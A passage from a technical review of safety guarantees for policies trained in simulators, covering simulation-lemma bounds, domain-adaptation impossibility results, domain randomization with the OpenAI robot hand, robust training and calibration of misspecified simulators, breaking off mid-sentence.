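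A safety claim fits this framework if it can be written as a reward. For example, a robot could receive a reward of 1 for each step on which it is still upright. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the episode ends after each step, so the value is the expected number of upright steps in an episode that lasts 100 steps on average.

Kearns and Singh proved that if a model's rewards and transition probabilities are all close enough to the true ones, every policy has nearly the same value in the model as in reality. Their proof uses the same split as the combined bound above, bounding the effect of very unlikely transitions additively and treating errors in the more likely ones as multiplicative.

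Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern form of the result. If the simulator's rewards are correct, a policy's simulated and real values differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the transition error, which is twice the largest per-step total variation distance. Because of the square in the denominator, the limit on the loss grows with the square of the episode's typical length. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01, the policy could lose up to 49.5 points out of 100. With an error of 0.05, the formula allows a loss of 247.5 points, which guarantees nothing because the policy can lose at most 100.

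Lobel and Parr found where the excess comes from. The usual proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh $\epsilon/2$ of the probability at every step. Over a long episode this adds up to more than all the probability there is. But an episode that has already separated from reality cannot separate again. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap, which shrinks by a factor of at most $1-\epsilon/2$ per step. With correct rewards, their limit is

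$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

| Discount factor | Transition error | Highest possible value | Largest loss, older bound | Largest loss, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.493 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 100 | 247.5 (vacuous) | 71.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 4,995 (vacuous) | 833 |

For very small errors the two bounds nearly agree, so the older one is adequate for a very accurate simulator. At a discount factor of 0.99, the older bound becomes vacuous once the transition error passes about 0.02, because it then exceeds the highest possible value. The new bound never exceeds that value, but a bound of 71.2 out of a possible 100 still gives little assurance of safety.

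People still use the older, quadratic bound. *CyberWorld* (2026), a paper on learned simulators for automated cyber defense, relies on a version of it. Part of the weakness of such guarantees comes from the proof rather than the simulator, and the newer bound would remove that part without any drawback.

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that no one can improve on their limit without further information. The system earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad state, which it can never leave. In one version of the world, a system that starts in the good state stays there forever. In the other, it moves to the bad state with probability $\epsilon/2$ at each step.

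Let the first version be the simulator and the second be reality. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01, the simulated value is 100. In reality the system slips with probability 0.005 per step, so its chance of earning the next reward falls from 0.99 to $0.99 \times 0.995 = 0.98505$. Its value is then $1/(1-0.98505)$, or 66.9, and the loss is 33.1, which is exactly the limit. The transition error has the same effect as a lower discount factor, which shortens the system's effective lifetime.

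The same approach works for episodes of fixed length. Suppose a robot earns a point for each upright step, over a thousand steps with a per-step distance of 0.001. It can lose at most about 368 of its 1,000 points, compared with 499.5 under the older bound. The loss of 368 is less than 63% of the points because the episodes that go wrong do so at different times and earn points until then.

These figures are for a policy chosen without regard to the simulator's errors. Developers often pick the policy that scores best in the simulator. The simulator may overrate that policy and underrate the one that would have been best in reality, so by Lobel and Parr's argument, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the limit. With a transition error of 0.01, that is 66.2 points out of 100. The same factor of two multiplies the total variation distance in lecture slides by Tian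 (2024), which cover a classifier trained in one domain and used in another.

The classic lemma also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. Many systems also use information from earlier steps, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that use the whole history.

Luo and colleagues stress a more serious limitation, which is that $\epsilon$ is the largest error over all states and actions. A simulator's developer usually knows only its average error on recorded data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) observe in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition.

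Luo and colleagues also give a version based on average error, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio. This version requires a much more accurate simulator to give a useful limit. At a discount factor of 0.99, an average divergence of 0.0001 gives a limit of 140 points on a 100-point scale, and even a divergence of 0.000001 gives 14. The limit grows further if the policy behaves differently from the one that collected the data.

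*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) uses a form of the guarantee that counts only errors in states that the relevant policies visit in the simulator. This is often more realistic, since a warehouse robot that never uses the stairs does not need an accurate simulation of them. If the simulator wrongly keeps the robot away from the stairs, that error still counts, because it occurs at the point where the real robot would have turned towards them.

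### When nothing links the two distributions

All of these bounds need a limit on the simulator's error. Research on classifiers trained in one domain and used in another has found that a developer can learn little without such a limit.

The usual setting has many labeled examples from a source domain and only unlabeled examples from the target domain. The source can be a simulator. For example, it might provide millions of street images with every pedestrian labeled, while cameras on real cars provide unlabeled images.

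Since total variation distance is impossible to estimate here, Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a measure that ignores most events. It counts only the sets of inputs on which two classifiers of the type under study could disagree. The researchers show how to estimate a measure of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs: the worse it does, the closer the domains are. Call the resulting distance $d$. Then for every classifier of that type,

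$$e_{\text{target}} \le e_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type achieves on the two domains. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier does well on both, and training on the source cannot be expected to help.

This bound is an improvement, but it would be hard to use as a safety guarantee. Measuring $\lambda$ takes labeled examples from the target, which the developer lacks. Estimating $d$ from samples adds another term to the bound. For a very simple classifier, such as a linear classifier with nine inputs, this term is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with 100,000 unlabeled examples from each domain. With ten million examples it falls to about 2 points, which is still far too large for a claim about rare failures.

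Could a cleverer method do without some of these terms? Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that in general it cannot. They consider three assumptions:

- the correct label for any given input is the same in both domains (researchers call this covariate shift)
- the inputs in the two domains are close, as measured by $d$
- some classifier of the chosen type does well in both domains, so that $\lambda$ is small

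The last two together are enough for successful learning. Combining the first with only one of the others is not enough, even though the first sounds the most reassuring.

In one example, inputs lie between 0 and 1. The source contains only odd multiples of some tiny number, all labeled 0, and the target contains only even multiples of the same number, all labeled 1. No input appears in both domains, so no input has conflicting labels. The points also alternate so finely that every interval holds nearly the same share of each domain, which makes $d$ tiny. Yet a simple classifier that labels the source perfectly mislabels almost all of the target.

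The general proof makes this worse by adding a second possible target with the same inputs but the opposite labels. The learner gets the same data whichever target is real. The error rates of any classifier it produces add up to 100% across the two targets, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time on one of them. More data does not help, because only the source examples have labels.

The theorems also bear on reweighting, a popular remedy in which developers give more weight to the source examples that resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct two tasks that give a learner the same data. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. Reweighting is still reasonable if the developer has good grounds, from outside the data, to think that the labeling rule carries over to the target.

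Even under stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David and Urner show this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, where they assume that the domains are very closely related and that some classifier from a small, known set is perfect on the target.

A policy that has passed every simulated safety test could face either of two real worlds, both containing something the simulator lacks, such as ice on the road. It handles the ice in one world and always crashes in the other. The simulated results are the same either way, so without an assumption linking the simulator to reality, the only valid upper bound on the real failure rate is 100%.

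Well-chosen assumptions can still give non-vacuous guarantees, as *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes. Such assumptions include a limit on the distance or the density ratio, and Kalai's "plausible sample". Developers can support them with well-tested physics or real measurements. For instance, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates a limit on the simulator's error from data, with a stated level of confidence.

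### Why worst-case bounds can overstate the loss

Total variation distance counts every difference between the simulator and reality, including ones with no effect on safety. If a program can tell simulated camera images from real ones 99% of the time, given equal numbers of each, the distance between their distributions is at least 0.98, and the additive bound is vacuous for any policy that uses those images. A program could probably do this for many simulators, but drones trained in simulation have still beaten human champions.

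Dann and colleagues give the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static matches reality poorly on any measure that compares everything, but it can still predict every policy's value perfectly. They argue that developers should judge simulators by how well they predict policies' values rather than try to reproduce noise. That seems right if the static is irrelevant, but a neural network might respond to it even though a sensible policy would not.

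An exact version of the simulation lemma shows which errors matter. It appears in lecture slides by Jamieson of the University of Washington, and in slightly different notation it is

$$V - \hat V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\Delta(s_t)\right].$$

Here $V$ and $\hat V$ are the policy's real and simulated values, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over simulated episodes. $\Delta(s)$ measures how much one step of simulator error changes the expected future value. It is the expected real value of the true next state minus the expected real value of the next state the simulator produces. An error that moves a robot from one safe spot to another contributes nothing, however large it is. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. The worst-case bounds assume that every error moves the system from the best possible future to the worst.

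The same transition error does much less harm when the system can recover from failure. In the two-state example, an error of 0.01 lowers the real value by 33.1 points out of 100 because the bad state is permanent. Suppose instead that a robot that falls has a 50% chance of getting up at each step, and that the simulator models this correctly but still never lets the robot fall. The transition error is the same, but the real value is about 99, so the loss is only about 1 point. The simulation lemma still gives a limit of 33.1 because it does not use the fact that falls are temporary. The general bounds are therefore closer to the actual loss for irreversible failures, such as a fatal crash, than for failures the system can correct.

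*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) compares one bound of this family with the actual loss in 525 configurations of two kinds of test problem. This bound uses the extra assumption that small differences between states lead to proportionally small differences in what follows, and it applies only if those differences do not grow too quickly as the system runs. The bound held in every configuration but was typically far too high: the median overestimate was about 29-fold for a standard control problem and 286-fold for an artificial one. In the worst configurations, however, the actual loss was more than 99.8% of the bound. A developer therefore cannot use the median overestimate to claim a smaller loss without evidence that their own system is not one of these worst cases.

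## Randomizing the simulator to cover the real world

Engineers seldom know a limit on the simulator's error, which these bounds require. A popular response is domain randomization, in which the simulator draws a new world for each episode, with different friction, masses, delays or lighting, and the policy has to cope with all of them. Engineers hope that the real world will then be like one more draw.

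Engineers choose which simulator parameters to vary and set a range for each, often centered on a measured value. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value from every range and keeps these values until the episode ends. Training favors the policy with the best average score over the draws. The policy is not given the values, but it usually has memory, so it can estimate from the first few seconds how heavy an object is, for example, and adjust its grip. The engineers then load the policy onto the real machine, often with no further training.

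### From random textures to a robot hand

Researchers had already randomized simulated physics, but Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, showed that randomization also works for images, even very unrealistic ones. They wrote that with enough variety in simulation, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation." They trained a neural network on simulated pictures to locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. In each picture they moved the objects, lights and camera, and covered every surface with random colors, gradients or checkerboards. On 480 real webcam pictures, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

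Controlling a robot hand is harder, because errors in the simulated physics affect everything that happens next. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn a block to one orientation after another (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). They varied the block's size by up to 5%, friction by up to 30%, weights by up to 50%, and joint damping by up to a factor of about three in either direction. They also added delays, slack in the motors, tracking markers that briefly froze, and small random pushes on the block to stand in for whatever else the simulator lacked.

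A trial ended after 50 successful rotations, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or spent 80 seconds on one rotation. The policy's median was 50 rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where its ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. A policy trained without randomization had a median of 0 on the real hand. Randomization increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100.

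A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let a program set the ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulated world. It widens a range when the policy does well at its edge and narrows it when the policy does badly there. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s². In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy completed at least half of a difficult scramble 60% of the time and the whole scramble 20% of the time. For the hand, solving a cube is as hard as scrambling it, since ordinary software works out the moves. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to get the angles from cameras, the success rates fell to 20% and 0%.

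For anyone who wants to draw a guarantee from a simulator, the retests of the block task matter more than the cube. Akkaya and colleagues scored each policy over 500 simulated trials and ten real ones, except in the first row, which repeats the 2018 result:

| Policy | Mean in simulation | Median in simulation | Mean on robot | Median on robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 50 | 18.8 | 13 |
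| Same policy, retested in 2019 | 33.8 | 50 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 50 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 50 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 50 | 32.0 | 42 |

Every policy has a simulated median of 50, the highest possible score, but the real medians range from 1 to 42. Even though the simulated tests were randomized, a policy that worked on the robot had the same simulated median as one that hardly worked. The unchanged 2018 policy got much worse on the robot, presumably because the researchers had since modified the hand. With only ten trials per policy, the figures are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

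By 2026 the method was routine. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), training in simulation is still the main way to teach robot hands to turn objects, and randomization ranges designed by language models now match those designed by human experts. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to damping vibrations. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to language models that use software tools, with garbled text and temporary errors in place of sensor noise and friction.

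Transfer remains weak for touch and for soft objects. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) describe a 2018 robot that learned to handle cloth in simulation. It succeeded about 90% of the time at the easiest real task, but only about 47% at hanging up a cloth. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer, including transfer between robots and between tasks. Only 15 had both a properly controlled comparison and a measure of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replications. So there is good evidence that transfer from randomized simulators often works, but very little evidence about how often it fails.

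### Why training on many worlds can work

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known theoretical explanation. It treats the simulator as a set of $M$ worlds, each a Markov decision process. Training draws each world with probability $1/M$. The paper assumes that training finds the policy with the best average score and that the real world is one of the $M$, though nobody knows which.

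Their "gap" is how many fewer points the policy scores in the real world than the best possible policy for that world. This differs from the gap between a policy's simulated and real scores. A policy with a small gap does nearly as well as if its designers had known the real world all along, but it may still be unsafe. If each step earns at most one point, the gap over $H$ steps can be as large as $H$.

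If every pair of worlds differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only as $\log^3 H$. Without that condition, it is at most

$$O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right),$$

which grows roughly as the square root of $H$. Here $D$ limits the average number of steps that a policy needs to get from any state to any other. In both cases the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

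A reference policy could first go to the situations where the worlds differ and rule out worlds that do not fit what it observes, then act as well as possible in the one that remains. It could lose up to $H$ points by picking the wrong world, so the chance of doing so should be about $1/H$. The number of observations needed for that grows only with the logarithm of $H$.

If two worlds are almost identical, the policy may never distinguish them, but it loses few points by confusing them. The loss is largest when the worlds differ by about $1/\sqrt{H}$ points per step, because the policy needs about $H$ steps to detect the difference and loses about $\sqrt{H}$ points in the meantime. Chen and colleagues prove that for some sets of worlds, no policy can avoid a loss of this order.

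We can bound how much worse the trained policy is than the reference policy without knowing exactly what it does. Suppose the reference policy's loss, measured against the best policy for each world, is at most $C$ points in every world. The trained policy has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its total loss across the $M$ worlds is at most $MC$. No policy can beat the best one in any world, so none of the losses are negative, and the loss in the real world is therefore at most $MC$.

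The limit for "worlds of our kind" in Kalai's proposal has the same form, with $q = 1/M$. Training draws all the worlds equally often, so the real world cannot be rarer than any other.

The theorem is more useful as an explanation than for calculating numerical bounds. With 100 worlds and a $D$ of 10, and assuming the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1, the square-root bound is vacuous for any episode shorter than about 2.6 billion steps, or about eight years at ten actions per second. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also criticizes how steeply these bounds grow with the number of worlds.

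The argument depends on memory, because a policy cannot rule out worlds if it keeps no record of past observations. Suppose a robot's motor is wired backwards in half of the simulated worlds, and the robot earns a point for each step in the right direction. A policy without memory must act the same way in both kinds of world, so over 1,000 steps it loses at least 500 points in one of them. A policy with memory can try the motor once, observe which way the robot moves, and lose at most one point.

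OpenAI's robot hand seems to have used its memory in this way. In 2018, two policies without memory managed medians of 3 and 3.5 rotations on the robot, while the policy with memory managed 13. In 2019, the policy's first flip of a simulated cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, and it slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory.

### When a wrong guess is permanent

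Experimenting is useful only if the policy can recover from its mistakes. The theorems assume that it can always get from any state to any other, and Chen and colleagues show that the guarantee fails otherwise. Their example is essentially a robot facing ten doors. One door leads to a room where it earns a point on every step, the others lead to rooms where it earns nothing, and it can never leave the room it enters. Each of the ten simulated worlds has the good room behind a different door. Although the real world is one of the ten, and the policy has memory and the best possible average score, it still chooses a wrong door 90% of the time and then earns nothing.

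Many of the failures that people want safety guarantees against, such as fatal crashes, are permanent in this way. The theorems do not strictly cover even OpenAI's hand, because it cannot pick up a block it has dropped. Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that the real hand sometimes dropped the object soon after a trial began, and suggested that the policy might have incorrectly inferred some property of its surroundings. A policy that identifies its environment by trial and error is most at risk at the start, when it has the least information.

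The theory also leaves out many robots. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all known bounds of this type need a finite set of actions, while most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

### When the real world is outside the set

The guarantee depends entirely on the realizability assumption, that the real world is one of the simulated ones. The average loss limits the real loss only because the real loss is one of the $M$ numbers being averaged. If the real world is not in the set, a low average puts no limit on its loss. Adding more simulated worlds does not help unless one of them is the real one.

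A policy can break a safety limit in reality even when the simulated worlds are close to the real one, although the bounds in the previous section show that a small enough error limits the damage. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives an example with two actions. Suppose the probability of reaching a dangerous state must not exceed 55%. With one choice of numbers, the more rewarding action leads to that state with probability 55% in every simulated world and 60% in reality. Training picks this action because it just meets the limit in simulation. The other action would have been safe, with probabilities of 50% in simulation and 55% in reality. The violation is no bigger than the simulator's error, but averaging over the simulated worlds cannot remove it because they all err in the same direction.

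The researchers saw larger violations on two real robots, a small race car and a four-legged walker. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the robots. An alternative from As and colleagues computes each next step in several simulated worlds and adds a penalty wherever the predictions disagree. It kept both robots within the limit, but was tested in only five trials for the car and ten for the walker.

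As and colleagues also prove a guarantee for their approach, but it requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the simulator's true error. Disagreement between simulated worlds is a reasonable sign of error when the real world differs from them in much the same way they differ from each other. If they all leave out the same effect, they may agree and still be wrong. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the mismatch with reality is limited.

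Engineers can only vary parameters that the simulator has, so they can easily leave out an effect. OpenAI's real robot hand sometimes got stuck when an edge of the object caught in a screw hole, and the simulated hand had no screw holes. The researchers also tried a ball, and the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suspected this was either because of the screw holes or because they had not randomized anything to do with rolling. Tobin and colleagues list other effects that simulators of the time left out, including parts that bend, slack in gears, and wear.

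Randomization can still give some protection against effects that nobody modeled. When Andrychowicz and colleagues removed the random pushes, delays and other stand-ins for such effects from training, the median on the real hand fell from 13 to 2. The 2019 hand could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, although it had not trained under either condition. The researchers did not measure how often it succeeded in these conditions. Random pushes are probably a poor substitute for a screw hole, which catches an edge in the same place every time.

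### How wide to make the ranges

If the parameter ranges are too narrow, the real world may fall outside them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that very wide ranges also carry a risk, because a policy trained on very different worlds may become overcautious even in the most typical one. For example, a robot trained to be ready for ice may walk slowly on carpet. The same work adds that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong lessons.

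Wide ranges also weaken the guarantee. With continuous ranges, the simulator never draws exactly the real world, so Chen and colleagues count the draws that come close. Let $\nu$ be the share of draws within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real world, and let $L$ limit how fast the policy's score changes with that distance. The gap is then at most

$$\frac{C}{\nu} + L\epsilon.$$

If an engineer doubles the width of 20 independent ranges as a precaution, the share of draws close to the real world falls by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, and the first term grows by the same factor.

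This worst case can happen. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a policy chooses between two actions for, say, 1,000 steps. The first always earns half a point. The second earns a full point in one world and less than a quarter of a point in the other 4,004. Trying the second action even once loses more than a quarter of a point in each of those 4,004 worlds, or over 1,001 points in total, while it could gain at most 500 points in the remaining world. So the policy with the best average never tries it. If the real world is that remaining world, the policy loses half of the available points, even though it has memory, can recover from any mistake and has trained on the real world.

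OpenAI's results seem to suggest the opposite, since the widest ranges gave the best transfer. Longer training may explain some of that improvement, but the table includes one comparison with equal training time, in which automatic ranges gave a median of 11.5 on the robot and narrower ranges set by hand gave 1. Perhaps the extra variety made up for errors elsewhere in the simulator. Dilution does little harm if one policy can do well in nearly all the worlds, as a policy with memory often can.

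Even wide randomization was not always enough. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot whose engineers had to improve the simulated motors as well as randomize the physics. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the robot first and randomizing only what remains uncertain, which seems sensible wherever engineers can collect real data to fit the ranges. He and Xu report that the choice of ranges is still largely empirical.

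### Training for the average or for the worst case

Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average score. Robust Markov decision processes replace the average with a minimum. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $U$ of possible worlds and looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in U} V_w(\pi),$$

where $V_w(\pi)$ is the policy's score in world $w$. If the real world is in $U$, the policy's real score cannot be lower than this minimum. It makes no difference how rare the real world is in the set, whether the policy has memory or whether it can undo its mistakes. For the robot with ten doors, the worst-case guarantee is a 10% chance of finding the good room, which is not much use but is at least correct.

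Suppose a warehouse robot can walk fast or slowly. Walking fast earns 10 points on 99 types of floor and 0 on the hundredth, where the robot always falls. Walking slowly earns 6 points on all 100. Training for the best average score produces the fast walk, which averages 9.9 points, while training for the best worst-case score produces the slow walk. If the designer then adds an oil-covered floor on which the slow walk earns 1 point and the fast walk earns 0, the average scores hardly change, but the worst-case guarantee drops from 6 to 1. Adding a simulated environment can never raise a worst-case guarantee, so designers who want a useful guarantee have to decide which environments to leave out, and the guarantee fails if they leave out the real environment.

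He and Xu describe two compromises between optimizing for average and worst-case performance. One trains on the worst-scoring share of the simulated worlds, and the other trains the policy against an opponent that learns to push the robot off balance. They think such caution is useful when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but sacrifices performance needlessly otherwise. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) defends optimizing for the average on similar grounds, because it can give a less conservative controller that still keeps the system stable with high probability.

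Worst-case training is also hard to carry out. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) explains that an exact solution requires searching for the worst world within the search for the best policy, so many researchers use approximations. Policies from such methods are not always safe in practice. When As and colleagues tried one risk-averse method on their four-legged robot, the robot followed commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. They used the method's default settings, so the robot might have done better with careful tuning.

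Both kinds of training still require the real world to be in the set, or close to it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) tries to avoid that assumption for systems that learn by imitating an expert. It gives the system a rule for stopping when it has left the conditions it trained in, and limits how much the system can lose before it stops, however different the new world is. That could work well for a warehouse robot, which can usually stand still, but a spacecraft has no safe way to stop during a landing.

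## Fitting a wrong simulator to real data

Engineers with recordings of the real system can calibrate the simulator, adjusting its parameters until its output matches the recordings, instead of guessing how widely to randomize them. Given enough of the right data, calibration will find parameter values that reproduce the real system if any exist. If none exist, calibration still produces an estimate, often with a reassuringly small margin of error, and a safety claim that relies on it can be badly wrong.

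### When some setting is correct

Offline domain randomization combines calibration with randomized training. Engineers begin with a log of transitions from the real system, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. They look for the distribution over simulator parameters that makes the log most probable, then train a policy on worlds drawn from that distribution. Let $P_\xi(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that a simulator with parameters $\xi$ moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. The engineers choose the distribution $p$, usually a bell curve, that maximizes

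$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\right].$$

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell prove in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* that as the log grows, the center of the bell curve converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. This happens because the true parameters have the highest expected score. With enough data, the actual scores of all candidates are simultaneously close to their expected scores, so a candidate far from the true parameters cannot have the highest score.

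When simulator parameters are drawn from overly wide ranges, draws close to the real world are very rare. Fitting the parameter distribution to real data would solve this problem. With enough data, more than half of the draws from the fitted distribution fall within any chosen distance of the true parameters.

Apart from technical assumptions, the proof requires that the real world be one the simulator can produce. The log must also contain enough information to identify that world, and the simulator must give every logged transition a probability above some fixed minimum.

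Identification can easily fail. We can infer the ratio of a robot's motor strength to its weight from a log of it driving around unloaded, but neither value separately, because a robot with twice as much of both would accelerate in the same way. The two robots would behave differently once they picked up a heavy box. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the fit converges to the set of distributions that explain the log equally well, and more data of the same kind does not narrow that set.

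Engineers can use the condition on logged transitions to detect some errors in the simulator. If the real system makes a transition that the simulator gives zero probability at every setting, the score is always minus infinity, and the engineers will notice. They lose this warning if they add so much random noise to the simulator that every transition has some tiny probability.

### The least bad wrong simulator

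Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a structure that can bear 200 newtons will survive a wind of 30 meters per second. The true drag at speed $v$ is $0.5v^2$ newtons, but the simulator only allows drag of the form $kv$. The engineer measures the drag accurately at speeds of 1, 2, and so on up to 10, and picks the $k$ with the smallest total squared error:

$$k = \frac{\sum v \times 0.5v^2}{\sum v^2} = \frac{1512.5}{385} \approx 3.93.$$

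At speed 30 the calibrated simulator predicts a drag of 118 newtons, so the engineer declares the structure safe. The real drag is 450 newtons, and the structure fails at any speed above 20.

More data of this kind makes the engineer more confident in the wrong answer. With one measurement at each speed, the standard 95% interval for the drag at speed 30 runs from 95 to 141 newtons; with a hundred, it runs from 116 to 120. The formula treats the simulator's misfit as random noise, which averages out, but the misfit is the same every time.

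When Bayesian methods use a set of models that does not include the true one, more data makes them concentrate on the model in the set closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) cites this result, which Berk published in 1966. In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White analyzed the same problem for maximum likelihood fits.

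When a simulator is wrong, the parameter value that fits best depends on how the engineer measures the misfit. If the engineer divides each error by the speed before squaring it, $k$ comes out at 2.75 instead of 3.93, and the predicted drag at speed 30 falls to about 83 newtons. Kelly and colleagues used four standard methods to fit a simple one-parameter model to data from a very different process. Two methods settled near the most sensible value, one favored several other values at once, and one ended up at the edge of the allowed range. They say it is hard to predict how some of these methods will behave.

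*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives an example in which the parameter has a physical meaning. A machine turns effort $x$ into work, and the simulator assumes the work is $\beta x$. The true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65, but the real machine also loses work to friction, so its output is $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. The table shows the estimates of $\beta$ from two ranges of effort, with the stated uncertainty in brackets.

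| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 measurements at the higher range of effort, the estimate differs from the true value by about 17 times its stated uncertainty. The estimates in the two columns also converge to different values, which could not happen if the simulator were correct. An engineer can therefore check a simulator by fitting it to separate ranges of the data and comparing the estimates. In the drag example, speeds 1 to 5 give a $k$ of 2.05 and speeds 6 to 10 give 4.24.

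Offline domain randomization does slightly better on the drag problem, because the spread of its distribution can absorb some of the misfit. If measurement noise is negligible, it fits a normal distribution for $k$ with mean 2.75 and standard deviation 1.44, and this spread does not shrink to zero however much data the engineer collects. The real structure fails every time at speed 30, while about one simulated world in 300 has a drag above 200 newtons at that speed, which might prompt someone to investigate.

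Fickinger and colleagues also bound the policy's added loss when no simulator in the family matches the real world. Over $H$ steps worth up to one point each, they prove that the mismatch adds at most $2H^2\delta$ points, where $\delta$ is the largest per-step total variation distance between the fitted simulator and reality. For a thousand steps, the bound is vacuous once $\delta$ reaches 0.0005. They describe the penalty as converging to the best approximation error that the family allows. That seems slightly optimistic, because the fit minimizes an average error over the logged situations, while $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere.

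### Common data and rare conditions

The engineer in the drag example had no measurements at speed 30, but including a realistic number of them would hardly have helped. If one measurement in 10,000 came from speed 30 and the rest came equally from speeds 1 to 10, then even with unlimited data the fitted $k$ would rise only from 3.93 to 3.95, and the predicted drag at speed 30 from 118 to 119 newtons. The fit minimizes the average error, and conditions this rare have little effect on the average. About 1.4% of the measurements would have to come from speed 30 for the simulator to predict more than 200 newtons there.

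Calibration can also give misleading results when the data stop just short of the dangerous conditions. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Its true peak temperature is 12.17, at time 2.24. Calibrating a slightly wrong simulator on 91 measurements up to time 2 gives a peak of 14.75, with a stated uncertainty of 0.38. With measurements up to time 4, which include the peak itself, the estimate is 11.85, with a stated uncertainty of 0.08. This is much closer but too low, which is the dangerous direction if the object must not overheat.

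Neural networks trained to infer a simulator's parameters from observations can fail in a similar way. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. For a rare Category 5 hurricane, such a network can assign high confidence to parameters that underestimate the peak surge. The review calls this a "silent failure" because nobody will notice it without separate checks.

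Even a simulator that fits common data perfectly can be wrong outside the range of that data. Suppose the engineer notices the curve in the measurements and switches to a simulator with drag of $0.5v^2$, which is exactly right at speeds 1 to 10. If the structure starts to vibrate violently above speed 25, the simulator omits the vibration, and none of the measurements at lower speeds could have revealed it.

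### Modeling the simulator's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed an influential remedy, which is to include the simulator's error in the calibration. For the drag example, this means writing

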